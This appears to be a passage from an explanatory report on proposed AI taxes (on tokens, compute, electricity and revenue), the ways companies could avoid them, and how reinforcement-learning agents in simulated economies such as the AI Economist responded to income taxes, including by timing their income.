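The token part of the tax therefore matters only when the value of the tokens a company processes (T) is more than 1.5 times its revenue (R). A company that sells $100 million of AI services and processes $100 million worth of tokens owes $3 million, based on its revenue. If it processes another $100 million worth of tokens for its own use, it owes $4 million, based on its tokens.

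How often that would happen depends on which tokens count. The press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens that companies sell, while a third-party summary, PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed. If only tokens sold count, the bill is largely a revenue tax, because sales of those tokens are already part of a company's revenue.

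Other proposals use other tax bases. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use according to the data it generates, along with digital advertising revenue and AI companies' excess profits (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, giving the public a 50 percent stake. Draft text that Senator Ron Wyden released in October would impose an excise tax on data-centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas wants data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity to pay 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies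 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours a year.

None of these measures makes an AI agent a taxpayer. Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* that the law give systems like ChatGPT the kind of legal personhood corporations have, and encourage or require their owners to put them in separate corporate shells. Ramzanali also lists AI personhood as an option. Unless a legislature adopts something like this, an agent's earnings are the income of the person or company behind it.

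### What each tax would measure

| Base | Quantity measured | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent earnings | Profit from the agent's work | The company that owns or uses it | Existing corporate income tax |
| AI revenue | Sales of AI services | The company that sells them | H.R. 10044, at 3 percent |
| Tokens | Number or market value of tokens | The model company, or a business running its own model | H.R. 10044, at 2 percent |
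| Compute | Arithmetic operations or chip-hours | The data-centre operator or cloud customer | Proposals only |
| Chips | Number or value of chips bought or shipped | Data-centre operators, importers and exporters | Tariffs and export fees |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | The data-centre operator | Virginia, at 1.1 cents |

Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A company that makes a loss would still owe a tax on revenue, tokens or electricity, which is one reason lawmakers like these tax bases.

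Electricity is the easiest of these tax bases to measure, because utilities already meter it. But the meter doesn't separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine, whose servers answer queries and also produce data that companies later use to train models. Virginia avoids this problem by taxing all the electricity a data centre uses, but it then has to define a data centre. Its definition excludes facilities whose main function is to provide internet access or communications, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026). An operator near that line therefore has a reason to describe its main function as one of those.

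### The company, the training process and the deployed agent

Economists call anyone who makes choices an "agent", which for tax purposes usually means the taxpayer. An AI agent is usually a program, which doesn't pay the tax. At least three things could respond to a 10 percent tax on tokens, each in a different way.

The company that runs the model owes the tax. It can raise its prices, steer customers to a smaller model, move its servers or change how it counts tokens. It has accountants and can take years to decide. Of the three, it is the most like the taxpayer in Saez's formula.

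The training process responds only to its reward, which doesn't include a tax bill unless the developers add it. They might subtract a small amount for every token the model writes, and training would then favour shorter answers. The effect on length would depend on how large the deduction is relative to the rest of the reward. The company sets the deduction, which need not match the tax rate.

A deployed agent is a trained model working on a task, usually with its internal settings fixed. It can only respond to costs it knows about. Suppose an agent has a $10 budget for a research task and a list of prices for the models it may use. If a tax raises some of those prices, the agent may send more work to the models that stayed cheap. Without the price list or the budget, it has no reason to change what it does.

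The tax office sees only the combined response of customers, developers and agents. If taxed tokens fall by 9 percent, customers may have bought less, developers may have trained models to write more briefly, or agents may have passed work to an untaxed model on the user's own computer. The measured elasticity is the same in all three cases, but different things would cause it to change. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model or building a data centre abroad takes much longer. An experiment that tests only deployed agents therefore can't measure the elasticity of a company's tax base.

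### How tokens and compute could leave the base

The easiest way to reduce a token count is to make each token cover more text. Model companies write their own tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a company redesigns its tokenizer so that a document takes 1,000 tokens instead of 1,300, a fixed charge per token collects 23 percent less on that document. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) recounts that the commentator Dave Friedman raised this problem in reply to the investor Mark Cuban, who had suggested a federal charge per token. Taxes on compute, electricity or revenue would still apply to the activity.

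A token tax set as a percentage of the price would raise the same amount when tokens get bigger, provided the company charges the same for the document as before. H.R. 10044 uses a percentage tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), the most detailed academic proposal, would also add a percentage to the customer's bill for tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez expect the tax to encourage more efficient tokenizers, but a percentage tax would do so only if the price per token stays fixed when tokens get bigger.

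Companies could also misreport their token counts, which would be evasion. Irwin and colleagues describe how a provider might report a different valid way of splitting the same text into tokens, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and an outside auditor can't see those tokens. Under their plan, cloud companies would first try to verify the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on the average run of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so enforcement today would need the inspections. Standard amounts could also be gamed, because if every run is taxed the same, a company can lower its tax by packing several requests into one long run.

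Using a smaller model reduces compute rather than the number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues imagine a provider that learns to generate the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half as many arithmetic operations. A compute tax then collects half as much, while a fixed charge per token collects the same amount. A percentage tax on the price of tokens collects an amount in between, depending on how much of the saving the provider passes on to customers. A smaller model is a good result if the tax is meant to save electricity, but a bad one if it is meant to replace payroll taxes, because the model may displace just as many workers.

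Businesses can avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines, which leaves no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a core weakness of their proposal, and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how its owner uses it. H.R. 10044 would charge the company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That could be hard to prove if the company hires fewer people instead of laying anyone off. A tax on chips would apply to self-hosting when the company buys the hardware, and a general compute tax would apply if the company reported its use. An electricity tax like Salinas's would not cover a server room below 1 megawatt.

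When AI work moves to foreign servers, domestic taxes on electricity, chips and compute no longer reach it, but a tax based on the customer's location still does. Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage of token taxes, since Greece or Argentina would collect revenue from its own customers wherever the model runs. The advantage disappears if the government taxes only domestic providers, which Friedman argued amounts to subsidizing foreign ones. Even a tax based on location needs rules about who the customer is, because a multinational could buy its tokens through an affiliate in a country without the tax. Sanders's bill includes provisions against moving offshore, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

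Finally, a company can train its model further so that it needs fewer tokens to answer. Suppose this cuts the reasoning for a certain kind of problem from 5,000 tokens to 500. If the price per token doesn't change, a tax on the tokens customers buy raises 90 percent less per problem. Taxes on compute, chips and electricity apply to training as much as to use, so they also cover the extra computing power the company uses in training. A revenue tax raises as much as before if customers still pay the same for the answer.

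A business can combine these routes. If it runs an open-weight model on rented servers abroad for its own staff, it buys no tokens and uses no domestic chips or electricity. Of the taxes discussed here, only a charge on the business as the deployer could apply, and the tax office would first have to find out what the business was running.

### Token taxes or compute taxes?

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute because they think token counts track the work AI does more closely. In their example, the code for a website displaces the same amount of human work however efficiently the model produces it. But they hold the number of tokens fixed, and different models can use very different numbers of tokens to write the same code. Friedman objects that a token is an internal accounting unit that doesn't measure value, work or energy.

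Falling prices are also a problem for a fixed charge. Friedman estimates that the price per token falls roughly 200-fold a year. At that pace, a charge worth 10 percent of the price in one year would be 20 times the price a year later. A percentage tax avoids this problem, although its revenue falls along with prices unless people use many more tokens.

Compute is simpler to measure. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes to training or to running models, and Irwin and colleagues concede that a compute tax may be easier to audit. The economist Simon Johnson has called such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes him and agrees that the tax would slow automation, but considers that a reason to oppose it. They mainly disagree about whether slower automation would be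 good, which a better estimate of the elasticity wouldn't settle.

A longer-run argument for taxing compute is that it could reduce inequality. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software is abundant, but a shortage of physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, limits growth, so the owners of that capital receive a rising share of income. They conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of this capital or its returns would reduce inequality. The argument is much weaker while people still do a large part of the work.

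Who a tax falls on also depends on where the owners live. Wossnig simulated a country that imports its AI and pays licence fees to a foreign owner. In the main runs, the fees are about an eighth of the country's output. Taxes on domestic compute or tokens largely miss this income, but a digital services tax on revenue earned in the country reaches it, as does a tax withheld from the fees as they leave. Irwin and colleagues would charge their tax where the customer is, so it is more like the digital services tax than a tax on domestic providers. For a country that imports AI, where the government charges the tax may matter more than whether it taxes tokens or compute.

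Irwin and colleagues accept that governments could tax both tokens and compute. The theory of shifting supports this, since a tax on the alternative recovers some of the revenue lost when activity moves. A compute tax would raise some revenue from businesses that run their own models at home, and a token tax would raise some from customers of foreign servers.

### Should businesses pay?

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), start from the taxes that AI might erode. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy:

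maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α)/(1 + ε·(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε is the elasticity of the taxed labour income. With ε at 0.25, the maximum is 52 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, and 19 percent when capital receives 80 percent. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments should rely more on taxing consumption. The government would tax the AI itself only in a more distant scenario, where AI systems consume resources for themselves.

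They would tax AI when consumers buy it and exempt it when businesses use it to make something else. They compare compute taxes to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution," in a passage the blogger djarid (2026) quotes in *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong*. According to the Tax Foundation, they have also advocated taxes on token generation and robots. Irwin and colleagues interpret their position as applying such taxes only to final consumption, and adopt the same rule.

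A tax preparer might buy $20 of AI services to complete a return and charge the client $200. A 10 percent tax on her sale would collect $20, part of it on the value the AI added. Also taxing her tokens at 10 percent would collect another $2, but it would give her a reason to do by hand some work that the AI does more cheaply. If she sells her service to another business, the extra cost passes into that business's prices too. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that input taxes pyramid in this way and reward firms for avoiding the taxed input rather than for producing efficiently. A theorem that Peter Diamond and Mirrlees published in 1971 supports this argument. It shows that a government should leave transactions between businesses untaxed if it can tax all final goods as it likes and certain other conditions hold.

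The exemption works well if the government taxes the preparer's own sale, as a value-added tax would, but the United States has no such tax. If Congress taxed tokens and exempted businesses, it would collect from people who chat with an AI model at home and get nothing from the preparer, even if she had used AI to replace an assistant. Irwin and colleagues want to make up for lost taxes on labour, yet their tax would exempt much of the AI use that displaces workers. For open-weight models, H.R. 10044 instead charges businesses because they are cutting workforce costs.

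The blogger djarid objects that Korinek and Lockwood would protect AI capital from tax in the near term while relying on measures such as voluntary promises by companies to share windfall profits. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a more technical reply. In its model, as in Mirrlees's, the government has to keep people from earning less than they could in order to gain from redistribution. At first, the risk is that cognitive workers will hold back in this way. AI lowers their wages relative to manual workers' wages, so they would have to work longer to match a manual worker's earnings, which makes holding back less attractive. The best policy is then to subsidise AI. Once AI has lowered cognitive wages so far that the risk comes from manual workers instead, the government should tax AI capital. Growiec and his co-authors say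 this happens when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. They don't calculate how high the tax should be, but they show that exempting business inputs is not always best when those inputs change relative wages.

### What anyone has measured

All these arguments depend on how strongly AI use responds to price, but the proposals contain little evidence about it. Irwin and colleagues list how AI-intensive firms respond to the price of model access as an open research question and give no figures. The growth of AI use as prices fell doesn't show how strong the response to price is, because the models also got much better over the same period.

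An estimate of how demand responds to a tax would have to cover all the companies taxed. If one company raises its price by 10 percent and its customers move half their use to competitors, the elasticity of demand for that company's tokens is about 5. A tax that raises every company's price by 10 percent gives customers no reason to switch, so total use could fall far less. Prices also fall so fast that the effect of a small tax would be hard to detect. At Friedman's rate of decline, a 2 percent tax that providers passed on in full would delay the fall in prices by about a day and a half.

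There is more evidence on data centres, but most of it comes from calculations rather than observed behaviour. Uptime Institute (2026) calculates that a 100-megawatt site running at 90 percent of capacity would owe Virginia about $8.7 million a year under the new tax. Even if the tax collects its full $600 million, that is less than a third of the roughly $1.94 billion in sales-tax benefits that Virginia's data-centre operators received in fiscal year 2025. Uptime Institute thinks the tax is unlikely to outweigh the state's incentives. The tax is also only a few months old and lasts two years, so operators have little reason to move buildings that will last for decades. If they stay, that will be only weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent tax.

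Experts disagree about what a larger change would do. In Leddy's survey of the debate, Tax Foundation analysts warn that ending tax breaks for American data centres could drive investment overseas, while Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute predicts that, given the demand, companies would build the data centres without the tax breaks. Irwin and colleagues cite a study by Ufuk Akcigit and others on how taxes affect inventors' moves between countries. That study measures a real response to tax, but a company can rent a server abroad without moving any inventors.

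Some rules that affect data centres are not taxes. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio electricity tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The money covers the cost of the grid, and a data centre can reduce the charge by reserving less capacity at the start. Its response would therefore reflect its forecasts of demand as well as its sensitivity to price.

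Export controls on chips, though not taxes, have produced the clearest examples of companies designing around a measured limit. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for sales to China of chips that reached set limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. The connection limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400. A year later the government dropped the connection test and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the official measure of performance, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

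A tax with a threshold could lead companies to design around it in the same way. Sanders's bill would cover companies that develop or sell models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A developer might therefore stop training just below that amount. But we can't infer from the chip designs how many developers would do this, or how small a tax would prompt it, because Nvidia could lose the whole Chinese market if a chip were just over the export limit, which is a much stronger incentive than a 2 percent tax.

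## How did learning agents in simulated economies lower their taxes?

AI taxes are too new to show how agents would respond to them, but learning agents have paid income tax in simulations since 2020, when Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce Research and Harvard released the first version of the AI Economist. The highest-earning agents in that experiment learned to lower their taxes by changing when they earned income.

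### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The agents move around a grid where wood and stone appear at fixed sites, and they gather these materials by moving onto them. At each step an agent can move, offer to buy or sell a unit of material, build a house or do nothing. A house uses one wood and one stone and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a building skill that differs between agents and never changes. Almost every action takes labour, which counts against the agent's reward. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues listed in a 2021 preprint, building a house takes ten times as much labour as moving one square. With training, the least skilled agents come to specialise in gathering and selling materials, while the most skilled agent buys materials and builds.

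In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues ran this economy with four agents and with ten. Each run has 1,000 steps, split into ten tax years of 100. At the end of each year, agents pay tax on their income at rates that differ across seven brackets. The thresholds come from the 2018 US federal schedule, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the agents, which noticeably weakens the tax in an economy this small. With four agents, each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so a 40 percent rate effectively costs it 30 percent.

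The planner, which sets the tax, is also a neural network. At the start of each year it picks a rate for every bracket, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Its reward is the change in social welfare, measured for example as total income multiplied by an index of equality. Like Mirrlees's government, it can't observe the agents' skill. Training is unstable because the agents and the planner learn at the same time, and high early taxes can teach an agent to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the agents without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate.

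For comparison, they also trained agents with no tax, with American rates and with rates from Saez's formula. In a simpler economy, where each agent chooses its hours once, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the ten-year economy with four agents, the planner's taxes did 12 percent better than the formula's on equality multiplied by total income. Agents responded to tax partly by earning less overall. In the 2020 version, total income was 11 percent lower under the planner's taxes than with no tax. But agents could also choose when to earn, because the economy lasted ten years.

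### Earning in alternate years

Suppose the tax is 40 percent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 40 coins each year, or 80 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second, it pays 40 on the first 100 and 20 on the rest, or 60 in total. It earns the same amount over the two years but pays a quarter less tax. If the two rates are swapped, the agent pays 60 coins on the uneven income and only 40 on the steady income.

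With T(z) for the tax on a year's income of z, and no tax on a year without income, an agent that alternates between nothing and 2z saves

2·T(z) − T(2z)

every two years. The saving is positive whenever the second z coins bear less tax than the first.

High earners in the AI Economist lowered their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. In one run in the 2020 paper by Zheng and colleagues, the most skilled agent did this and paid less tax than if it had earned its average income every year. The researchers saw this behaviour under both Saez's formula and the planner's taxes. The formula mostly produced rates that fell as income rose. In the 2022 version, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates on income between 160 and 510.

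The agents did not shift income from one year to another under the American rates, which rise with income. At those rates, an agent earning 200 coins a year would owe about 91 coins over two years, but about 115 if it earned 400 in one year and nothing in the other.

Each agent could see the information it needed to time its income: the current tax rates, how much of the tax year had passed and the marginal rate at its income so far. The rules also made timing easy because income is the change in an agent's coins over the year. Wood and stone don't count until the agent sells them or builds with them. A builder that takes in 150 coins and spends 50 on materials for next year's houses has a taxable income of 100. All the agents shared one neural network during training, so a trick that one discovered became available to the rest.

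Alternating between busy and lean years was easier for these agents than it would be for most people. Each house they build in a year takes the same effort, whereas a person who works double hours for a year usually finds the extra hours harder. The agents also don't need to spend anything in a lean year, because their utility depends on the coins they have accumulated. They do lose something by delaying income, because training discounts a reward that arrives one tax year later by about 18 percent.

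Zheng and colleagues chart the saving relative to smoothed income but give no average figure for it. A saving also does not by itself show that the agents learned to time their income. Any fluctuation in income lowers the tax bill when rates fall with income and raises it when rates rise, even if the income fluctuates only because the wood has run out. The contrast with the American rates could therefore appear even if the agents' incomes varied equally under both schedules. A stronger test would be whether incomes vary more when variation lowers the tax bill.

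Some evidence suggests that the tax schedule changed where incomes fell. Under the planner's taxes, at least 64 percent more annual incomes landed between 204 and 510 coins, where rates were low, than under the other tax systems. The number of incomes above 510 coins was 92 percent lower. This is consistent with agents trying to keep their higher-earning years in the low-rate brackets, although a change in how much they worked could also have contributed.

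The planner collected less tax as the agents did more to time their income, but its taxes still raised more revenue than any of the alternatives. A government could remove the incentive to time income entirely by charging a flat rate or by taxing average income over several years. In the two-year example, a flat 30 percent tax collects 60 coins however the agent spreads its earnings.

None of this was evasion, because the agents had no way to hide income. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have hidden it if they could.

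The agents may also have lowered their taxes by trading less. In the 2020 version, the most skilled agent gathered more of its own materials under Saez's formula than under the planner's taxes, and bought less from the others. Tax rates that fall as income rises could encourage this. If a gatherer taxed at 40 percent sells 10 coins' worth of wood to a builder taxed at 20 percent, the gatherer owes 4 more coins and the builder owes 2 fewer, so the trade raises their combined tax by 2 coins. A builder that gathers its own wood avoids that extra tax, much as a company avoids a tax on purchased tokens by running its own model. Zheng and colleagues report that this loss of specialisation reduced the income from building, so avoiding a tax on trade would also have reduced output here.

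### What people did under the same taxes

For the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play in the same world in groups of four. The players faced no tax, the American rates, average rates from Saez's formula and a fixed schedule taken from the planner, in random order. The planner's schedule, called "Camelback" for its shape, taxed middle incomes more heavily than the others did. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, made up of $5 plus a bonus that grew with their utility.

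Applied to human players without retraining, the planner's schedule did significantly better than no tax and about as well as Saez's formula on equality times total income. On a measure of welfare that gives more weight to players with less money, it did better than all three alternatives. These results exclude the 14 games, out of 125, in which players produced very little, often because of connection problems or because someone stopped playing.

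Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the players timed their income, and the game gave them little chance to. Each game lasted five minutes, with tax years of 30 seconds. The screen showed the tax rates and the time left in the year, but it also showed how many more houses players could profitably build that year, which encouraged them to plan one year at a time. The researchers had also removed trading because they couldn't find an interface that players could use well enough.

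Human players also often blocked one another's access to wood and stone, sometimes trapping a rival in a corner, which the trained agents did not do. Players produced much less than the agents, so the researchers divided the bracket thresholds by three to keep people spread across all the brackets. The welfare results are therefore weak evidence about whether people and agents have similar elasticities. Outside the laboratory, people do time their income when they expect rates to change, as American executives did before the 1993 tax rise. Alternating between high and low incomes year after year under a stable tax schedule would take more planning, and savings to live on in the low years.

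### Larger and faster simulations

Training runs of the AI Economist took days. *EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it without the map, so that agents gather, trade and make coins without moving around. A population of 100 agents trains in about 13 minutes, so an economist could change one rule at a time and retrain the whole population after each change. Taxes again made incomes more equal and slightly reduced total income. As before, the government taxes each period's earnings and shares out the revenue equally, so when tax rates fall as income rises, agents can still gain by moving income between periods. With 100 agents, each one gets back only 1 percent of the tax it pays, which makes the incentive to avoid tax closer to that in a real economy.

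*TaxAI*, by Mi, Xia and colleagues, is closer to the models that economists use. It simulates up to 10,000 households whose productivity changes unpredictably from year to year, in an economy calibrated to real data. Each household chooses how many hours to work and how much to save, and pays tax on income, wealth and consumption. A household that spends its money instead of saving it owes less wealth tax but pays consumption tax straight away, so the government recovers some of the lost revenue.

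Households in TaxAI have less reason to alternate. With h for hours worked, the effort of working costs a household h^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where γ is a positive number, so each additional hour is harder than the last. If γ is 1, working double hours in one year and none in the next costs twice as much effort as working steadily. Households also value consumption in each year separately, so they would need savings to get through a year without work. The income tax itself leaves a household with

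(1 − τ)·i^(1−ξ)/(1 − ξ)

out of an income of i, where the government chooses τ and ξ. When ξ is above zero, marginal rates rise with income and alternating increases the tax bill. Only a government that set ξ below zero would reward it.

Mi and colleagues report that the trained households learned to avoid tax, and list "tax evasion behavior" among the paper's keywords. But the tax formulas use each household's true income and wealth, so households can't hide either and can avoid tax only through choices about work, saving and spending. Mi and colleagues also compare their simulation, TaxAI, with an earlier simulation of 100 households, the RBC model, which taxes income at a flat rate, so the timing of income can't reduce the tax.

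### Simulations with hidden income

Evasion adds a gamble to the agent's problem. Suppose it hides x coins from a tax at rate τ, the tax office audits it with probability q, and an audit costs it the unpaid tax plus a fine of f times that amount. Compared with honest reporting, its expected gain is

τ·x·(1 − q·(1 + f)).

At a tax rate of 40 percent, with a 5 percent chance of an audit and a fine equal to the unpaid tax, hiding 100 coins of income gains an agent 36 coins on average. An agent trained only to maximize its expected income would hide everything it could as long as the chance of an audit was below 50 percent. The tax rate affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one, so a small change in the rate would have no effect on this agent's evasion, while a small change in enforcement could start or stop it completely.

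Taxpayers who dislike risk are harder to predict, but learning agents have helped. In a 2018 study, Nikolaos Goumagias, Dimitrios Hristu-Varsakelis and Yannis Assael used reinforcement learning to find how much income a risk-averse firm would conceal when facing random audits, penalties and occasional tax amnesties. Many other simulations of tax compliance use scripted taxpayers, whose reaction to an audit follows probabilities the modeller chose. Researchers can use these simulations to compare ways of selecting people for audit, but the scripted taxpayers can't discover a scheme that nobody programmed.

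Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues at MIT wrote a program that searches for such schemes by a process called co-evolution. It keeps one population of tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions, and another of audit rules, which score transactions for suspicion. The program retains the schemes that lower the tax bill without attracting an audit and makes variants of them. It also retains the audit rules that catch the current schemes. In tests based on a known American scheme involving partnerships, the two populations changed in cycles. When the audit rules began to catch one version of the scheme, another spread. An elasticity measured at one point in such a cycle might not hold at the next, even if the tax rate stayed the same.

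The models therefore differ in which responses they could reveal:

| Model | What the agents choose | Work less | Move income between years | Hide income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Gathering, trading, building | Yes | Yes | No |
| EconoJax | Gathering, trading, making coins | Yes | Yes | No |
| TaxAI | Working hours and saving | Yes | Yes, at a cost in effort | No |
| Goumagias and co-authors | How much income to conceal | No | No | Yes |
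| MIT co-evolution | Sequences of transactions | No | No | Yes |

No row of the table combines all three responses. A trained agent in the AI Economist might have stopped alternating its income if it could have hidden it instead, and we can't tell whether a firm that can only conceal income would rather have produced less. Later economies use language models instead of agents trained from scratch, which allows a wider range of responses.

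### When the agents cannot respond

A tax can also appear to have no effect on behaviour because the simulated agents cannot change what they do. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested taxes, audits and other rules in SWARM, a simulation where agents propose interactions that may help or harm. One experiment charged agents for a share of the harm they were expected to cause. This is a Pigouvian tax, meant to make harmful activity less attractive.

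Raising the charge from zero to the full expected harm reduced total welfare from 262 to −67 without making the agents less harmful. Toxicity, the average probability that an accepted interaction is harmful, was 0.315 at all six levels of the charge.

Welfare fell by about 33 points for every tenth of the harm that agents had to pay for, in an almost perfectly straight line, as it would if the agents kept interacting in exactly the same way and paid a larger bill. Aiersilan and Savitt confirm that the agents were largely rule-based and treated the charges as "mere accounting penalties". Because the agents could not adapt their behaviour, an elasticity calculated from this experiment would be zero by design and would not show how learning agents respond to a tax. The fall in welfare also looks worse than it would under the AI Economist's rules, because SWARM subtracts the charge from the agents'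 payoffs without paying the money back to anyone.

Some of SWARM's agents exploited a rule, but only because they were scripted to. These "threshold dancers" behave just well enough to keep the system from freezing their activity. Of the seven scenarios Aiersilan and Savitt tested, the one with three threshold dancers had the highest welfare, at 355, and a toxicity of 0.353. This result shows how much a population can gain by staying just inside a limit, but not whether agents would learn to do so.

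In a companion experiment with the full charge for harm, Aiersilan and Savitt let the standard for accepting an interaction adjust over time. Compared with a fixed standard, toxicity fell by 34 percent and welfare recovered strongly. They also report that welfare recovered when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. Because the adjustable standard changes the rules, the 34 percent drop doesn't measure the agents' own response to the charge. Measuring that response would require an experiment that varies only the charge while agents learn under a fixed standard.

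## Does an elasticity measured on learning agents give the right tax rate?

In a simulation, researchers can change the tax rate, retrain the agents and calculate the elasticity from the change in their income. They can then check whether Saez's formula produces the best tax with that elasticity. Zheng and colleagues tested the formula in two economies. The formula worked in the simpler one, but in the trading economy the measured elasticity was less than a third of the value that gave the best results.

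### Agents who do not affect one another

The simpler economy has 100 agents, and each chooses once how many hours to work. An agent with hourly wage ν who works l hours earns z = l·ν, and its utility is its after-tax income minus the effort of working:

u = (after-tax income) − c·l^δ.

Wages range from 1.24 to 159.1. Agents don't trade, so an agent's best choice depends only on its own wage and the tax. In the 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues set δ at 3.5. An agent works until the effort of another hour, c·δ·l^(δ−1), equals the after-tax pay for that hour, (1 − τ)·ν. Its hours are therefore proportional to (1 − τ)^(1/(δ−1)), and the elasticity is 1/2.5, or 0.4, at every wage. (This ignores the 1 percent of its own tax that each agent gets back.) An extra coin is worth the same to an agent however many it has, so there are no income effects, and the short version of Saez's formula fits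 this economy almost perfectly.

Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to maximize a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents. Its tax rates closely matched those from Saez's formula, and the difference in welfare over five training runs was not statistically significant. Welfare was much lower with no tax or with American rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the match as within statistical noise.

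The match shows that a planner can learn the right answer by trial and error when that answer is already known from theory. It is weaker evidence about measured elasticities, because Zheng and colleagues chose the formula's elasticity by trying many values and keeping the one that produced the highest welfare. If the formula is right for this economy, that search should have ended near 0.4.

### Two elasticities for the same four agents

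In the trading economy with four agents, Zheng and colleagues obtained the elasticity in two ways. One was a regression. They set a flat tax, with the same rate on every coin, trained the agents under it and recorded their total income Z. They repeated this for a range of rates τ and fitted the line

log Z = ê·log(1 − τ) + log Z₀,

where Z₀ is total income without a tax and the slope ê is the elasticity. The slope was about 0.87. At that value, raising a flat tax from 20 to 40 percent reduces total income by 22 percent.

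A flat tax makes the regression more reliable because every agent faces the same rate whatever it earns. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues instead used the 30,000 most recent individual incomes and the marginal rates on them. Under Saez's formula, those rates mostly fell as income rose, so high earners would have kept more of each extra coin even if nobody had responded to the tax, which tends to inflate the estimated elasticity.

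The other method was to search for the value of e that gave the highest welfare. Zheng and colleagues put each of a range of values into Saez's formula, trained the agents under the resulting taxes until their behaviour settled, and measured welfare. They did this three times for each value. Welfare was highest when e was about 3, whether they measured it by weighted utility or by equality multiplied by total income. *LLM Economist* (2025), a later experiment with language models as taxpayers, also chose one of its Saez schedules by searching for the highest welfare.

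The planner's 12 percent lead was therefore over the best version of the formula that the search found. The formula did worse when it used the measured elasticity.

The gap is large enough to change policy. With a at 1.5 and g at zero, the top rate is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.87), or 43 percent, with the measured value and 18 percent with a value of 3. A government that relied on the regression would set more than twice the rate that the search favours. Saez and his co-authors' whole range of best estimates for people moves the top rate by about as much. (The a of 1.5 comes from American data, so 43 and 18 percent are not rates from the simulation.)

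### How a tax on one agent lowers another's income

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions between agents, which Saez's derivation leaves out. In the trading economy, only the most skilled agent earned enough to face the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate was higher, that agent bought less wood and stone. Prices and the number of trades fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were below the bracket.

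Suppose a higher rate leads the builder to buy 30 units of wood instead of 40, and the price falls from 5 coins to 4. The gatherers' sales drop from 200 coins to 120. The government loses tax on those 80 coins, but Saez's formula includes only the tax lost from the builder. Of the 80 coins, 30 are a transfer to the builder, who now pays one coin less for each unit it still buys. A planner that gives more weight to poorer agents counts this transfer as a loss. Both effects favour a lower rate on the builder, which the formula gives when e is higher.

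The regression could easily miss this, even though it used everybody's income. When a flat tax rises, the builder's demand for wood and the gatherers' supply of it both fall, so the price may hardly move. A higher rate in the top brackets reduces only demand. Zheng and colleagues don't make this argument, but it supports their explanation.

### What else the value near 3 includes

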